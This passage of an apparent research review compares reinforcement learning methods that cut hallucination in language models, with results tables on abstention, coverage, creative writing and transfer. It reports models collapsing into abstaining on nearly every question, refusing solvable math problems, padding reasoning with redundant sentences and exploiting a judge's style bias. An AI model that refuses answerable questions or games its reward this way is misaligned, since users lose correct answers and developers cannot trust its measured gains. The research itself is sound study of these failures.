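Pan and colleagues add this term after GRPO has calculated the advantages, because changing the reward itself would also affect the other answers in the group. For example, if a hard question gets one right answer, four wrong ones and three abstentions, the right answer has an advantage of +1.98 under TruthRL's reward. If the reward for each abstention were $1 - 2\hat{p}$, which is 0.6 here, that advantage would fall to +1.34, even though rare right answers are the most important for the policy to learn from. When they made this change to the reward, average accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower than with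 TruthRL.

TIAR leaves the threshold unchanged. Its extra term has the same sign as the advantage it adjusts, positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative when the reverse is true. The term therefore strengthens TruthRL's incentive in both directions, which may be why the measured gain was small.

Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested it on the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises or missing information. They scored its abstentions with an F1 measure that is lowered by both needless and missed abstentions. TIAR scored higher than TruthRL on 17 of the 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good, TIAR would still win on 17 or more datasets by chance over a third of the time. Each method was also trained only once. Pan and colleagues claim the best scores in five of six categories, but this holds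 only if results for Llama and Qwen3-8B are pooled and ties count as wins.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, estimate difficulty before abstention training begins. Their method, AWA-RL, is for models that search Wikipedia over several steps before answering. They first measure how often an ordinary trained version of the model answers each question correctly. During abstention training, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, while abstaining on a question with an earlier success rate of $p$ earns

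$$1 - p^{\gamma}$$

The "courage" factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstention less rewarding. When $\gamma$ is 0.2, the model gets 0.37 points for abstaining on a question it used to get right 10% of the time, 0.13 at 50%, and 0.02 at 90%. If the success rate has not changed, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when that rate is above about 25%. AWA-RL also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains more often across a batch than the earlier success rates predict.

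A fixed reward for abstaining gave very unstable results. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without first showing it examples of how to search, a reward of only 0.05 made it abstain on 99.9% of questions. Answering would have earned a higher average reward at any success rate above 5%, and the same model reached 49% accuracy when abstaining earned nothing. GRPO may have amplified the small reward. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of +2.65 whether it earned 0.05 points or 1 point.

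The fixed reward worked better when they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of searching and reasoning from a stronger model. Here are averages over three benchmarks for models with this preparation:

| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all questions | Abstained | Right, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
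| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, $\gamma$ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |

With $\gamma$ at 0.2, AWA-RL beat the fixed reward of 0.2 on both measures of accuracy. When the incentive to abstain was stronger, AWA-RL with $\gamma$ at 0.5 gave more right answers than the fixed reward of 0.4, but a slightly smaller share of its attempts were right.

AWA-RL needs an extra trained model and a round of sampling to estimate the success rates, and these estimates may go out of date as the policy learns. Wei and colleagues tested a version of TruthRL that used fixed difficulty labels. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and, where none was right, rewarded only abstention. With retrieved documents, this left the share of wrong answers almost unchanged at about 19% and slightly reduced accuracy. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model learned. AWA-RL's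 batch-wide adjustment may help with this, but the results do not separate its effect from that of the success rates.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method could make models refuse more often on subjects they know less about, including minority cultures and topics in less common languages.

*Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) takes a different approach by adding a cost for needless abstention. If abstaining on an answerable question costs $d$ points, the threshold for that question becomes

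$$\frac{\lambda - d}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and a deduction of 0.5 for abstaining on an answerable question, the model should answer whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being right. The deduction does not apply to questions with no answer, so abstaining on them still scores higher than guessing. This could help prevent a collapse into abstaining on everything, because answering is less likely to score worse than abstaining on average. But a model may not know the answer to an answerable question. A model that has never seen Marant's year of birth would lose points for admitting that it doesn't know.

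None of these adjustments can help once every answer in a group is an abstention. GRPO gives all eight answers an advantage of zero if they earn the same reward, even when that reward is negative. TIAR leaves the advantages unchanged in a group of only abstentions, because $\hat{p}$ is undefined there.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A single penalty also sets the same threshold for every user, although a doctor may need far more certainty than someone playing a quiz. Wu and colleagues (2026) address this with behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning. As Pan and colleagues describe it, the user chooses a value $t$ between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns $2t - 1$ points, while a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1. Answering then scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. If $t$ is 0.9, abstaining earns 0.8 points, which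 is also the average score for an answer with a 90% chance of being right.

This allows one model to serve users with different needs, but the model still chooses whether to abstain during training, so the collapse argument could still apply at high $t$. Training on a wide range of values might reduce the risk of collapse, because at low $t$ even doubtful answers are worth attempting.

Damani and colleagues (2026) instead have the model report its confidence. They add a Brier score for the reported confidence to the reward for a correct answer. If the model reports confidence $c$, and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the Brier score can be written as

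$$1 - (Y - c)^2$$

The model earns the highest average score by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 earns an average of 0.79 points. Reporting complete certainty earns 0.70, and reporting 0.5 earns 0.75.

Che and colleagues recommend this kind of reward as the remedy for collapse. The model answers every question during training, so it can't avoid the penalty by abstaining. Developers apply a confidence threshold only when they deploy the model, for example by replacing any answer below 75% confidence with "I don't know". They can later change the threshold without retraining the model.

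The Brier score must be combined with a reward for correctness. On its own, it would give an average of 0.79 points to a model that has a 30% chance of being right and reports a confidence of 0.3. The same model could earn a full point by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues show that a model always has an incentive to be right if a correct answer earns more than 1 extra point, and they used 2 in their experiments.

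They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with this reward on the same mixture of questions that had caused the collapse. The share of questions that passed the confidence threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The average squared error of the confidence reports fell from 0.27 to 0.22, which is still large, since reporting 0.5 every time would give 0.25. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an error of 0.05.

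These experiments did not test whether the model can state its confidence reliably in words. Che and colleagues measured confidence with a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. They also cite Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that the confidence models express in words depends more on how committed they are to an answer than on whether it is correct. The reward could correct this in principle, but it depends on accurate marking. If a checker gives credit to hedged answers that are not really right, the model learns to report too much confidence in them.

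## What does less fabrication cost in coverage, creative writing and reasoning?

A model that abstains too readily gives its users fewer right answers. A factuality penalty may also lead the model to leave out important points, write worse stories, or become weaker at mathematics or code. Two studies looked for such side effects. Chen, Asai and colleagues found almost none, but Wang and colleagues, in *From Refuse to Richness*, found that a similar reward reduced both coverage and the quality of creative writing. Both studies trained Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing reward.

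### Binary RAR

Chen, Asai and colleagues' method, binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR), gives an answer 0 if the retrieved passages contradict it and 1 if they do not. Under the checker's instructions, leaving out information does not count as an error.

The training prompts came from WildChat conversations that GPT-4.1 had selected for containing checkable facts. Before training, the researchers ran a Google search for each prompt, using a reference answer as the query, and stored up to ten web pages. They dropped prompts with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search selected eight passages for each new answer, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole answer in a single pass. This was two to four times as fast as checking each claim separately with VeriScore.

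These are the results for Qwen3-8B after different kinds of training:

| Training | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average of ten general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| Quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 | 60.6 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
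| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |

The error rates are calculated per claim for long answers and per question for short ones. The ten general benchmarks include tests of knowledge, reasoning and code, as well as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers to general prompts.

The quality judge was a language model that rated answers from 0 to 10. Training on its ratings increased errors in long answers and barely changed the AlpacaEval score. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1.

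With Binary RAR, the average score on the ten general benchmarks rose by 0.6 points, but scores on all three instruction-following tests fell by 0.8 to 2.0 points. The largest gain was 4.0 points on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. For Qwen3-4B, however, the BBH score fell by 2.4 points and the average fell from 58.7 to 58.2. Because the two models are similar but their scores moved in opposite directions, the changes may be mostly noise, and the safest reading is that Binary RAR had little effect on general ability.

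Long answers lost little correct information. After training, biographies had less than half as many claims but almost as many correct ones. Answers on AlpacaEval also became shorter, but their win rate, unadjusted for length, stayed almost the same (59.4% before training and 59.3% after).

The drawback was clearer on short questions. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", the share of GPQA questions that the model answered correctly fell from about 49% to 44%, while the share it answered wrongly fell from 50% to 28%. Users who can easily check an answer might prefer the original model.

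Two features of the experiment make Binary RAR look better than it otherwise might. First, the researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which limited the damage the method could do. This is a sensible way to train a model, but the results only show how far errors can fall before other abilities decline substantially, not what happens if training continues. Second, the researchers used the same benchmarks to decide when to stop training and to report the outcome.

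The VeriScore result is hard to reconcile with the stopping rule. The researchers ended that run at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to prevent losses on AlpacaEval, but the score still fell by 23%. They do not explain why they reported that checkpoint.

The VeriScore reward was also a weak baseline. Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it as the share of supported claims, with no term for detail or relevance. In the earlier experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, rewarding precision alone lowered the win rate below 50%, and adding a relevance term raised it back above that level. The AlpacaEval score of 42.2 therefore shows the harm from rewarding precision alone, and the full Meta method might have scored much higher. The drop was also smaller for Qwen3-4B, from 41.7 to 38.4.

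### Why an all-or-nothing reward can preserve good answers

In the version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Chen, Asai and colleagues say they prove that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less probable while preserving the distribution of error-free ones. A result of this kind follows from the standard training objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

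At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't increase the total. This means that $r(y) - \beta\log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$ must have the same value for every answer. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every error-free answer has a reward of 1, so training multiplies its original probability by $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. This factor is the same for any two error-free answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, so it cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

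$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}$$

Suppose two biographies of Marant are both error-free, and the original model was three times as likely to write the livelier one. At the optimum, the trained model has the same three-to-one preference. If the prompt asks for a story and no possible answer contradicts the documents, every answer earns a reward of 1 and the probabilities do not change.

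The balance between long and short answers can still change. Suppose 80% of the original model's answers are long and 20% are short, and that a quarter of the long answers and all of the short ones are error-free. Out of every 100 answers, 20 long ones and 20 short ones are error-free. If training removes all the others, short answers rise from 20% of the total to 50%, even though the relative odds of any two error-free answers stay the same.

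The shift is greater for obscure subjects. If only one long answer in a hundred is error-free, short answers rise to 96% of all answers, and a user who wanted a full biography would rarely get one.

The derivation also doesn't explain why Binary RAR did better than VeriScore. If the reward is factual precision, every error-free answer again earns 1, so the same formula preserves the relative odds of those answers. The difference must come from the checker's mistakes or from what happens before training reaches the optimum.

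Both causes are plausible. Padding raises an answer's precision, but it can't raise the reward under Binary RAR, because an extra claim never turns a 0 into a 1. VeriScore also penalises true claims that lack search evidence, which puts specific answers at a disadvantage against generic ones.

In one experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, training ended far from this optimum. With $\beta$ at 0.001, the policy learned to write brief, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. At the theoretical optimum, the two settings should be indistinguishable, because both make an answer with an error extremely unlikely. The paper doesn't name the model, but it was probably Qwen3-4B, since the main run for Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without a similar loss. Apparently, $\beta$ has to be tuned separately for each model.

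GRPO may contribute to the drift towards short answers. The version that Chen, Asai and colleagues use divides each answer's contribution to the training objective by the answer's length, so it reinforces each word in a short error-free answer more strongly than each word in a long one.

### When a strict reward reduces coverage

Wang and colleagues tested five rewards on 4,000 training prompts. Half of the prompts came with a document, and the other half were open questions from WildChat. Their strictest reward, $G$, is 1 if every factual sentence in an answer has support and 0 otherwise. The others combine $G$ with the following terms or leave it out:

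- the checklist coverage score $C$, described earlier
- a relevance term $w$, which is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 if not
- the number of supported sentences, $F$

| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
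| $G$ | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| $G + 0.1\ln(1+F) + 0.1w$ | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| $0.5G + 0.5C$ | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| $0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1w$ | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| $C$ | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, and it also uses checklists for scoring.

The strict reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but coverage, CL-bench scores and creative writing got worse. The checklist alone more than doubled the number of factual sentences, but the share of fully supported answers fell to less than one in ten. The mixture of all three terms improved every measure, although it raised the share of fully supported answers by less than a third as much as the strict reward did.

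A mixture makes longer answers worth attempting because an unsupported sentence no longer reduces the reward to zero. Suppose a full biography of Marant covers the entire checklist but has only a 10% chance of being fully supported, while a brief one covers 30% of the checklist and has a 60% chance. Under the strict reward, the full biography earns 0.1 on average and the brief one earns 0.6. Under the mixture, ignoring the relevance term, they earn 0.45 and 0.42 respectively.

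The fall in average coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 overstates how much the strict reward reduces coverage. About 70% of the fall comes from one of the four benchmarks, a version of FActScore in which the model writes biographies without documents. Coverage there fell from 0.39 to 0.04, but it ended up below 0.05 with all five rewards, including the one that rewarded only coverage, so the strictness of the reward can't be the reason. Something common to all the training runs may have caused the fall, or the original model may have been scored differently.

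Wang and colleagues set this benchmark aside in their discussion because they think the model's limited knowledge determines the result, yet they keep it in the averages. The other three benchmarks alone give a different picture:

| Average of three benchmarks | Fully supported answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Strict reward | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Mixture of three terms | 0.36 | 0.65 |

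The strict reward still reduced coverage, but by 0.05 instead of 0.125. The mixture's coverage advantage is also larger than in the published average.

Most of the remaining loss was on FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied document. Coverage there fell from 0.60 to 0.43, and the number of factual sentences fell by about half. On LongFact, which asks open questions, coverage rose slightly. The two judges gave opposite results on the final benchmark, a version of FActScore with documents. Under the strict reward, coverage fell from 0.82 to 0.68 when scored by Gemini 3 Flash but rose from 0.36 to 0.53 when scored by the open model GPT-OSS-120B.

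Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The strict reward and the version with detail and relevance both greatly reduced coverage, from 0.364 to 0.163 with one and 0.223 with the other. The paper's main results and its per-benchmark results are inconsistent about which reward produced which figure. In early runs with the strict reward, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, so the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

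Support can improve without reducing coverage. *Reinforced Informativeness Optimization for Long-Form Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rewards individual pieces of information after checking them across sources, and reports gains in both factual recall and faithfulness. Its results agree with the mixture's, since both methods reward information as well as penalising errors.

### Creative writing

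Wang and colleagues used creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard and had GPT-4.1 compare each answer with one from a fixed open model. The strict reward cut Qwen3-4B's win rate from 20.8% to 10.8%.

A penalty for unsupported facts could affect stories even though they contain almost no checkable claims. The same network writes both stories and biographies, so a tendency to write brief, cautious biographies could carry over to stories. Lin and colleagues kept story prompts out of their factuality pairs, which stops training from penalising invention directly but would not necessarily prevent this carry-over.

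Length may explain much of the result. The reward that produced the fewest factual sentences on the four main benchmarks also had the lowest creative-writing win rate, and the one that produced the most had the highest. GPT-4.1 may have picked stories that were longer or answered the prompt more fully, even if they were no more imaginative. Wang and colleagues do not report win rates adjusted for length.

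They credit the checklists with improving creative writing, but their results suggest that the relevance term was at least as important when the reward also included $G$. Adding a checklist to the strict reward raised the win rate to 18.0%, still below the original model's. Adding detail and relevance instead raised it to 20.6%. Among the rewards that included $G$, only the mixture with both a checklist and relevance improved on the original model, with 29.2%. The checklist worked best without any penalty, at 37.6%.

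The smaller differences could be due to chance. If the test had 250 prompts, a win rate near 20% would have a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. Chance could then explain a fall from 20.8% to 18.0%, but would be unlikely to explain a fall to 10.8%. The results for the DeepSeek model are even less certain because it won fewer than 6% of comparisons whichever reward was used, and the text and table give different figures for it.

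A win rate is also a weak measure of creativity, because GPT-4.1 could easily choose a polished but conventional story over an original one. Measuring originality would require a different test, such as comparing how much a model's stories differ from each other before and after training. Chen, Asai and colleagues report only overall scores for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so their results do not help here.

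### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, since Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score rose from 41.7 to 43.0 under Binary RAR and its Arena-Hard score hardly changed. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain it either, because both studies used it.

A more likely cause is the difference between testing for contradiction and testing for support. Suppose each claim has a 2% chance of being contradicted by the evidence and a further 10% chance of having no evidence either way:

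| | Five-claim answer | Twenty-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing a test for contradiction | 90% | 67% |
| Chance of passing a test for support | 53% | 8% |

The short answer is about 1.4 times as likely as the longer one to earn the reward under the test for contradiction. Under Wang and colleagues' test for support, it is almost seven times as likely, which gives the policy a much stronger incentive to write less. Their judge can use general knowledge for open questions, which should reduce the number of claims it marks as unsupported, but it is instructed to be strict.

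Chen, Asai and colleagues tried other versions of their reward. Together with the strict reward from *From Refuse to Richness*, they cover all four combinations of test and scoring:

| | Reward depends on the share of claims that pass | Whole answer passes or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test for support | AlpacaEval fell | Coverage and creative writing fell |
| Test for contradiction | AlpacaEval fell | Little change (Binary RAR) |

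Only the combination of a test for contradiction and a single verdict on the whole answer avoided a clear loss. This evidence is only suggestive, because the four results come from two studies with different training data and different ways of reading the answer. Having the checker read the whole answer was not enough by itself. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had the checker rate answers from 0 to 10 instead of giving a verdict, the policy learned to exploit its bias towards certain styles.

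The KL penalty may be just as important. Even Binary RAR produced short, uninformative answers when $\beta$ was too low. Wang and colleagues do not state their value of $\beta$, so a weaker penalty may have let their policy change much more. Their learning rate was also three times as high as Binary RAR's.

The stopping rule used by Chen, Asai and colleagues probably widened the gap. It would have ended a run long before any general benchmark fell by half, whereas Wang and colleagues evaluated completed runs.

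The studies measured different things. Chen, Asai and colleagues counted correct claims in biographies, and that count can stay constant even if the most important claims disappear. Their AlpacaEval score adjusts for length, so it could hide a loss caused by shorter answers, although the unadjusted win rate was also stable. Wang and colleagues found their clearest loss of coverage in answers based on supplied documents, which Chen, Asai and colleagues did not test. On LongFact, the benchmark most like Chen, Asai and colleagues' tests, the strict reward did not reduce Qwen3-4B's coverage either.

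Training Qwen3-4B on the same prompts with both tests and several values of $\beta$ would show which explanation matters most, but neither study did this. For now, the evidence favours a test for contradiction with a carefully chosen $\beta$ for developers who want to change as little else as possible. Developers who must have a source for every statement need a test for support, and for them adding a checklist to the reward is the better protection against thin answers.

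### Mathematics and general reasoning

Binary RAR had little effect on reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 92.8% to 93.4% on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, and from 80.7% to 82.3% on Minerva, a set of harder scientific problems. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by 0.4 points on GSM8K and rose by 1.0 on Minerva. Chen, Asai and colleagues suggest this is because their training prompts had little in common with mathematics or code. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, one model's accuracy on GSM8K fell by about 5 points, but that model was trained to refuse unanswerable mathematical problems.

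Other methods apply the penalty to the reasoning itself. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) proposes factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), which checks each sentence of a model's reasoning against Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with phrases such as "wait". The reward is the average of these scores plus 1 point for a correct final answer.

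FSPO then adjusts the training signal for each sentence. If the response has a positive advantage but one sentence wrongly gives Marant's birth year as 1871, the words in that sentence get a negative advantage of the same size. In a response with a negative advantage, a supported sentence gets a positive advantage. So the model can learn from a true step even when its final answer is wrong.

The table shows percentage scores before and after FSPO. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems. Higher scores on TruthfulQA and HaluEval-QA mean fewer hallucinations.

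| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 65.2 → 89.5 | 35.7 → 75.5 | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.2 → 89.4 | 51.6 → 74.7 | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.5 → 86.2 | 33.1 → 68.3 | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 |

Most of the improvement in mathematics probably has nothing to do with factuality. The training data included 8,000 mathematical problems, with a reward for correct answers, and only 2,000 factual questions. Ordinary GRPO trained on the same data is a fairer comparison. Li and Ng report that FSPO did better than GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA throughout training, with responses of similar length.

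Accuracy on MATH-500 also depended on the number of factual questions in the training mix. It was similar with 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions but lower with 8,000. Li and Ng suggest that too much factual training may weaken mathematical reasoning. Using more than 2,000 factual questions did not improve results on HaluEval-QA.

HaluEval-QA is a limited measure of fabrication. The model chooses between a true and a false answer, so random guessing should score about 50%. Two of the three models started well below that, which suggests that they had trouble with the task's format or instructions as well as with facts. Some of their improvement may come from handling the format or instructions better.

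### Reasoning from supplied documents

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied smaller reasoning models, with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. Their method, FaithRL, also checks each sentence of the reasoning, here against a document supplied with the question. When it finds an unfaithful sentence, it cuts the response just before that sentence and has the model continue from there. Training can then compare two continuations of the same faithful beginning.

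FaithRL also scores the sentences directly. If the final answer is wrong, the whole response receives −1. If it is correct, each faithful sentence receives 1 and each unfaithful sentence receives −1. Nie and colleagues found that this encouraged the model to pad its reasoning with correct sentences that contributed nothing, as also happens in long answers, so they subtract points when sentences repeatedly restate an earlier one.

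Each pair of figures below shows the percentage of answers faithful to the document, followed by accuracy (an F1 score for how closely the answer matches the reference answer). Both are averages over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | FSPO | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
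| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

FaithRL improved both measures in all three models. FSPO had almost no effect on the two Qwen3 models, which is another reason to doubt that FSPO caused the large gains in Li and Ng's main results. GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, made the Qwen3 models slightly more accurate but less faithful.

The penalty may be less important to FaithRL than resampling. When Nie and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without resampling, only 67.2% of its answers were faithful, up from 66.2% before training, but accuracy still rose to 54.3. The scores for individual sentences therefore seem to have helped the model find correct answers, while most of the improvement in faithfulness depended on resampling.

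Training also made the reasoning more faithful. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, the share of unfaithful sentences in the same model's reasoning fell from 21% to 7.5% for correct answers and from 41% to 14% for incorrect ones. A different model from the one used in training judged these sentences.

Unfaithful reasoning can matter even when the final answer is right. Nie and colleagues took such cases and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the mistaken steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of them. That figure overstates the danger, because the researchers kept only the question that caused the most errors out of five written for each case. Training with FaithRL raised the share of faithful answers to these questions from 41% to 66%, while GRPO raised it to 53%.

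*Beyond Correctness* (2026) similarly reports that, in models that answer from retrieved documents, rewarding faithful reasoning improved both faithfulness and task performance compared with rewarding only the outcome.

These gains are plausible because a model that misreads its document is likely to answer incorrectly. Faithfulness and accuracy may not go together on problems that require a long chain of deduction, where a useful step may have no support in any document. Nie and colleagues report that FaithRL also works in mathematics and commonsense reasoning, but consider the evidence insufficient for more complex tasks such as long-form writing, dialogue and reasoning about code.

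## Do gains from training carry over to benchmarks the model was not trained for?

Gains from a factuality penalty usually carry over to new questions of the same kind. They carry over less reliably when the answers have a different format, or when the model must answer from memory instead of from a document. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, and the benchmarks described as "unseen" range from new questions in a familiar style to entirely different tasks.

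### New questions that call for long answers

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions that Llama 4 had written, then tested it on six other sets of questions that call for long answers. LongFact is the closest of the six to the training data, because Llama 4 worked from examples in a part of LongFact that the researchers did not use for testing. If the model had only adapted to that style, its precision should have risen most on LongFact, but it rose least there:

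| Benchmark | Precision | Gain in points | Supported claims per answer | GPT-4o preferred it to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 19.4 | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 19.5 | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 21.2 | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 22.0 | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 23.8 | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
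| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 32.6 | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |

LongFact also had less room for improvement than Factory-Hard. In relative terms, the share of unsupported claims fell by 49% on LongFact, 42% on Factory-Hard and 29% on Biography. It fell by about half on AlpacaFact and FactBench-Hard too, so a benchmark's similarity to the training questions seems to have made little difference to precision.

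The LongFact and FAVA results are especially useful because the number of supported claims hardly changed, so the model cannot have raised its precision there by leaving out true claims. The averages imply about 15 fewer unsupported claims per answer on LongFact and about 20 fewer on FAVA.

Gains in helpfulness carried over less evenly. GPT-4o chose the trained model's answers over the base model's clearly more often on LongFact and Biography, but about equally often on the other four benchmarks. The largest gain in precision, on Factory-Hard, is the least convincing, because GPT-4o chose the base model's answers slightly more often there even though the trained model made 12 more supported claims per answer. Reasoning before answering may have helped the model recall more facts, but adding true statements that do not answer the question would explain both the extra claims and GPT-4o's choices.

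VeriScore measured precision on all six benchmarks, so the consistency of the gains does not rule out a habit that merely suits VeriScore.

### New short questions

Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL only on CRAG and also tested it on three unseen sets. Natural Questions asks for single facts, HotpotQA requires the model to combine facts, and MuSiQue requires several steps of reasoning. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B without retrieved documents:

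| Benchmark | Wrong | Right | Abstained after training | Right, of attempted questions, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (used in training) | 48.1% → 8.7% | 30.6% → 24.9% | 66% | 74% |
| HotpotQA | 60.7% → 12.7% | 24.6% → 22.5% | 65% | 64% |
| Natural Questions | 60.1% → 25.0% | 27.7% → 23.5% | 52% | 48% |
| MuSiQue | 76.7% → 5.3% | 7.9% → 3.6% | 91% | 40% |

The model abstained on 91% of MuSiQue questions and lost more than half of its right answers. When it did answer, it was right only 40% of the time. If only wrong answers are counted, it still did better on MuSiQue than on the benchmark it had trained on.

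The reward makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The model was right on well over half of the questions it attempted on CRAG and HotpotQA, but on less than half of those it attempted on Natural Questions and MuSiQue. Llama 3.1 8B had a similar pattern, with 70% of its attempts right on CRAG, 64% on HotpotQA, 59% on Natural Questions and 34% on MuSiQue.

Training still helped on every test set. Before training, only 9% of Qwen's attempts on MuSiQue and 32% on Natural Questions were correct. The models had partly learned to recognise questions they could not answer correctly, but they did this best on the kind of question they were trained on.

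Gains in right answers may carry over to other benchmarks less well than reductions in wrong answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues included quiz questions from TriviaQA in their training data. On TriviaQA's test questions, Qwen3-4B's wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. On SimpleQA, which they did not use in training, wrong answers fell further, from 70.6% to 13.0%, but right answers fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.8%.

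On SimpleQA, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from about 4% to 12%. That is still low, but it is consistent with the reward, which gave 0.1 for a refusal and so favoured answering whenever the chance of being right was above 10%.

### From factual questions to mathematics

Wei and colleagues also tested models trained on CRAG on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

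| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| TruthRL | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |
| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |

R-Tuning is a supervised method. Before fine-tuning, the researchers replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" for every training question the original model never answered correctly. The resulting model refused almost every mathematics problem, although the original could solve most of them. Its rate of wrong answers was half of TruthRL's, so it would rank first on hallucination rate alone.

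The last two rows suggest why some methods did so badly. Fine-tuning on correct answers alone probably taught the model to answer without working through the problem, which does little harm on factual questions but greatly lowers accuracy in mathematics. The model kept most of its accuracy when it was fine-tuned on its own reasoning.

### From long answers to short ones

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained on prompts from real conversations, then tested the models on PopQA's short questions and GPQA's multiple-choice questions as well as on long answers. The error rates below are for Qwen3-4B:

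| Training | Errors, long answers | Errors, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 68.7% |
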